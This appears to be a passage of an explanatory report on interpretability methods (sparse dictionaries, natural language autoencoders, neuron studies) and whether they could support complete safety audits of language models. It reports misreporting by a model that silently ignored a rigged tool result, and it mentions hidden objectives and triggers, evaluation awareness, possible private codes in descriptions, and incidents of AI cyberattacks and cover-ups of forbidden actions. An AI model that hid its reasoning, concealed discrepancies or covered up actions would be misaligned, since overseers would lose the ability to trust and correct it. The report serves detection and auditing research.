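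This pattern is bad for a safety audit, because secret triggers and specialised dangerous knowledge are likely to be rare. The dictionaries' training text also included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Templeton and colleagues considered this a superficial problem that better data could fix, and many of their latents responded to images although the dictionaries were trained only on text. But they thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature, and that covering all layers with their methods would take more computing than training the model had.

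### Errors in the reconstruction

Researchers often measure how well a dictionary reconstructs activation vectors by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

If the average squared distance from the mean is 20 and the average squared error is 7, the dictionary explains 65% of the variance. The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries each explained at least that much.

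Some of the remaining 35% comes from "shrinkage", in which the penalty on total activity makes an SAE's latents less active than they should be. If the Golden Gate Bridge latent has an activity of 5 when it should have 6, the reconstruction is wrong even though no concept is missing, so the 35% is not the share of concepts that the dictionary misses.

A dictionary can also explain nearly all the variance and still miss something important. Suppose it lacks a direction that accounts for half the variance on one token in a million. Adding that direction would raise the variance explained across all tokens by only about 0.00005 percentage points.

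Korznikov and colleagues, who tested partly random SAEs in 2026, also trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. Nobody can calculate the share of features recovered for a real model, because there is no list of its true features.

Another test is to replace the model's activation vectors with the reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that researchers should convert this drop in performance into lost training compute. By that measure, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

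A toy calculation shows why a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in training compute. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the avoidable 0.3 is proportional to compute^(−0.15). Training with a tenth of the compute would raise the avoidable part to 0.42 and the total to 2.12, an increase of only 6%.

Leo Gao, who led the work on OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, broadly agreed with Bushnaq. That dictionary had reduced GPT-4's performance to roughly that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thought Bushnaq's claim seemed true, but warned that the conversion is hard to do accurately.

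Reconstruction was still a problem in 2025. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts they tested. To study a particular prompt, they added correction terms that restored the original output exactly. These terms have no interpretation, so an auditor can't tell whether they contain anything dangerous.

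### Concepts and behaviours that need several latents

A concept with no latent of its own may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. An auditor could describe both latents correctly without learning that the model can represent the city.

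A model could represent dangerous knowledge as a combination of latents for ordinary chemistry and laboratory procedures. Checking the combinations would take far more work than checking the latents individually. If 300 latents are active on a token, they form 44,850 pairs, and a concept might need three or more latents.

Latents at different places in a text can also interact. In November 2025, Anthropic described an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in a set. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to chance.

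The explanation involved attention heads, which compare a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one and take more information from tokens that match well. Latents for detecting harm affected the keys, and a latent for refusal affected the query. Together they reduced attention to the correct answer, so the heads that would normally have picked it out did not.

An investigator studying the refusal latent alone would probably have tested whether it made the model refuse requests, and might never have thought to try multiple-choice questions. But suppressing that latent restored accuracy to 93%, so a steering experiment on the right prompts would have revealed its role. Interactions like this make an in-depth investigation harder, but it can still be useful.

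Even a perfect dictionary would leave some connections difficult to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that latents affect one another through activation vectors with far fewer dimensions than there are latents, so the latents' directions have to overlap. In the earlier example of three colours in two dimensions, anything that reads the red direction also receives −0.5 from green, whether or not green is relevant to its function.

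Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections linked latents that were never active together in millions of tokens. Suppose an auditor finds a strong connection from a latent for being unobserved to one for deception. The connection could be an accident of geometry, or part of a mechanism that operates only in rare situations. To tell which, the auditor would need text that activates both latents, which might be very hard to find.

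### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders don't use a dictionary. The system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026 has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation vector and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then predicts the original vector from those paragraphs alone.

The researchers first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, after which the systems explained 30–40% of the variance. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbalizer when the reconstructor's vector was close to the original, which raised the figure to 60–80%. Because the descriptions can use any words, they can express a concept that would need its own latent, or a combination of latents, in a dictionary.

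This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code that hides information in word order or list format. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording.

#### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

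Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne.

The same thing happened in transcripts with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish replies. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so the descriptions had led them to a cause they could check independently.

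In another case, the researchers rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's. Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought the model had noticed the conflict without planning to deceive anyone.

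They checked this explanation using SAE latents. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. Here the dictionary helped test a hypothesis that came from elsewhere, and doing so required studying only a few latents.

The researchers also had AI agents investigate the model with a hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more often than agents with the comparison tools, and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

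#### The limits of written descriptions

The descriptions often contain false details. In one, the false detail was that the text mentioned a particular collection of Korean royal records. The text was about Korean history but did not name that collection. General themes were more likely to be right than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but has no such check for a claim about what the model believes.

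The researchers partly addressed this for evaluation awareness. When they changed test scenarios in ways that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, the descriptions changed as expected. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the description of at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens did. This rule flagged two of 50 ordinary Claude Code transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. These results support using the method to measure awareness across many transcripts, though any single description could still be wrong.

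The main limitation of natural language autoencoders for ruling out dangerous behaviour is that they describe one activation at a time. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so an auditor can at least tell when every one has been investigated. The number of possible activations is practically unlimited, and the auditor may never read one from the situation in which a hidden behaviour occurs. An auditor using natural language autoencoders therefore doesn't have to investigate millions of latents, but does have to choose prompts that create that situation.

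### Going back to neurons

An auditor could instead study the model's neurons. Neurons are part of the model, so the auditor can list all of them, and using the full set introduces no reconstruction error. Their number is also fixed, whereas researchers can always train a larger dictionary that splits latents further.

The main objection has been that neurons have too many unrelated functions. Cammarata, writing for Goodfire in October 2026, argues that most neurons that appear to have unrelated functions have extended one function to related cases as they learned. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Besides the roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B with one main function, Cammarata estimates that 7% have two related functions and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how much weak activity the researcher includes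 and what counts as one function.

#### Evidence from a larger study

A month later, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

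For each neuron, they then grouped the situations in which it was active by what it did. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions, and a model using these could predict with 95% accuracy which passages would activate a neuron.

In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage the method could have repaired. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

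The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the inactive passages were chosen at random, so a description that is too broad can still score well, as with labels for latents. The 73% figure is better evidence because it depends on predicting the neuron's activity token by token and on how that activity affects the model.

Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program reached similar conclusions in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's activations as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to seemingly unrelated texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

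Researchers have also found that they usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so an investigator can make sense of them. But the fact has no neuron of its own, just as New York City may have no latent of its own. An auditor who had read every neuron's description would still need to work out which combinations of neurons store dangerous knowledge.

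Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests practical uses. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given further training. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. These results are promising for finding problems, a task that doesn't require an auditor to understand every neuron.

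#### Objections to the neuron results

The results may depend on the text researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's explanations would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety auditors care about unusual inputs like these, and a neuron could have a different function in them than in ordinary text.

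The model's design may matter too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked selective partly because the models had already sorted the tokens between experts. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

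*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in the image model AlexNet, directions combining many neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than individual neurons did. This older result may not apply to modern language models, and Cammarata argues that changes in architecture have made neurons much easier to interpret.

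Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome, so independent replications would be especially valuable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Whether neurons solve the problem of numbers

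inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep on a token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 286,000 is 21.5% of the total, Gemma 3 27B has about 1.33 million neurons.

The table compares this with Google's dictionaries for the same model, assuming 10 hours per investigation.

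| Units in Gemma 3 27B | Number | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.33 million | 6,650 |
| Positive and negative poles, counted separately | 2.66 million | 13,300 |
| Latents, with one dictionary of 262,000 at each place | 49 million | 245,000 |

Studying neurons instead of latents would reduce the work by a factor of about 37, or 18 if each pole needs its own investigation. Part of the reduction comes from covering less of the model, since the dictionaries also describe attention output. An 18-person team would still need about 370 years to investigate the neurons by hand. If each neuron took as many tokens as DAFI uses on a latent, AI agents could investigate them all with about 1 trillion tokens, far fewer than they would need for the latents.

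Some neurons would remain unexplained. If 2–4% of Gemma's poles resisted explanation, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, people would have 53,000 to 106,000 left to investigate. A large organisation could manage the several hundred person-years of work this would take, but investigations are least likely to succeed on these poles.

Following what the model does on a particular token may be harder with neurons than with latents. Keeping 286,000 neurons means about 4,600 in each of Gemma's 62 layers, while each Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had fewer than 300 active latents in its one layer. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the neurons probably preserve the model's predictions better. Under the assumptions of the earlier toy calculation, a 2.9% rise in loss corresponds to training with about a third of the compute, compared with a tenth for the GPT-4 dictionary.

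Arora and colleagues found that neurons were about as sparse as SAE latents, but they were tracing the circuits behind particular outputs, which need only the neurons that affect those outputs. This sparsity could help an auditor investigate one incident, though accounting for everything the model does would require more neurons.

### Anthropic's new priorities and the case for complete coverage

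Full decomposition is no longer the top priority of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey said in December 2026 that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current work includes monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that doesn't appear in their written output, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Incidents that need investigating have also included cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what the model was representing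 when it acted, and they can find out without a complete list of its latents.

These reasons are largely about urgency. They support devoting fewer resources to full decomposition now, but they are weak evidence that it can't work. The incomplete dictionaries and uninterpreted connections are stronger evidence, but they apply mostly to particular methods.

Complete coverage could still bring large benefits. Amodei hopes developers could look inside a model to block jailbreaks and establish what dangerous knowledge it has. This might also let people use AI in financial and safety-critical settings where even a few mistakes could do great harm. Monitoring can't offer the same assurance, because it detects a behaviour only after something has triggered it.

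Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seems safe in training will remain safe in use. Such a test would need explanations that hold in situations unlike those in which researchers developed them. A complete account of the model's mechanisms would support such predictions better than a collection of successful investigations.

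Full coverage also looks more practical than it did in 2024, because agents can now investigate millions of units and a model has a fixed set of neurons to work through. Researchers could test a complete audit on a small model in which another team had planted several hidden behaviours. The auditors would study every neuron, attention head and important interaction, then say which behaviours from a longer list were present and which were absent. How often they wrongly called a behaviour absent would show how far to trust a complete audit that finds nothing wrong.
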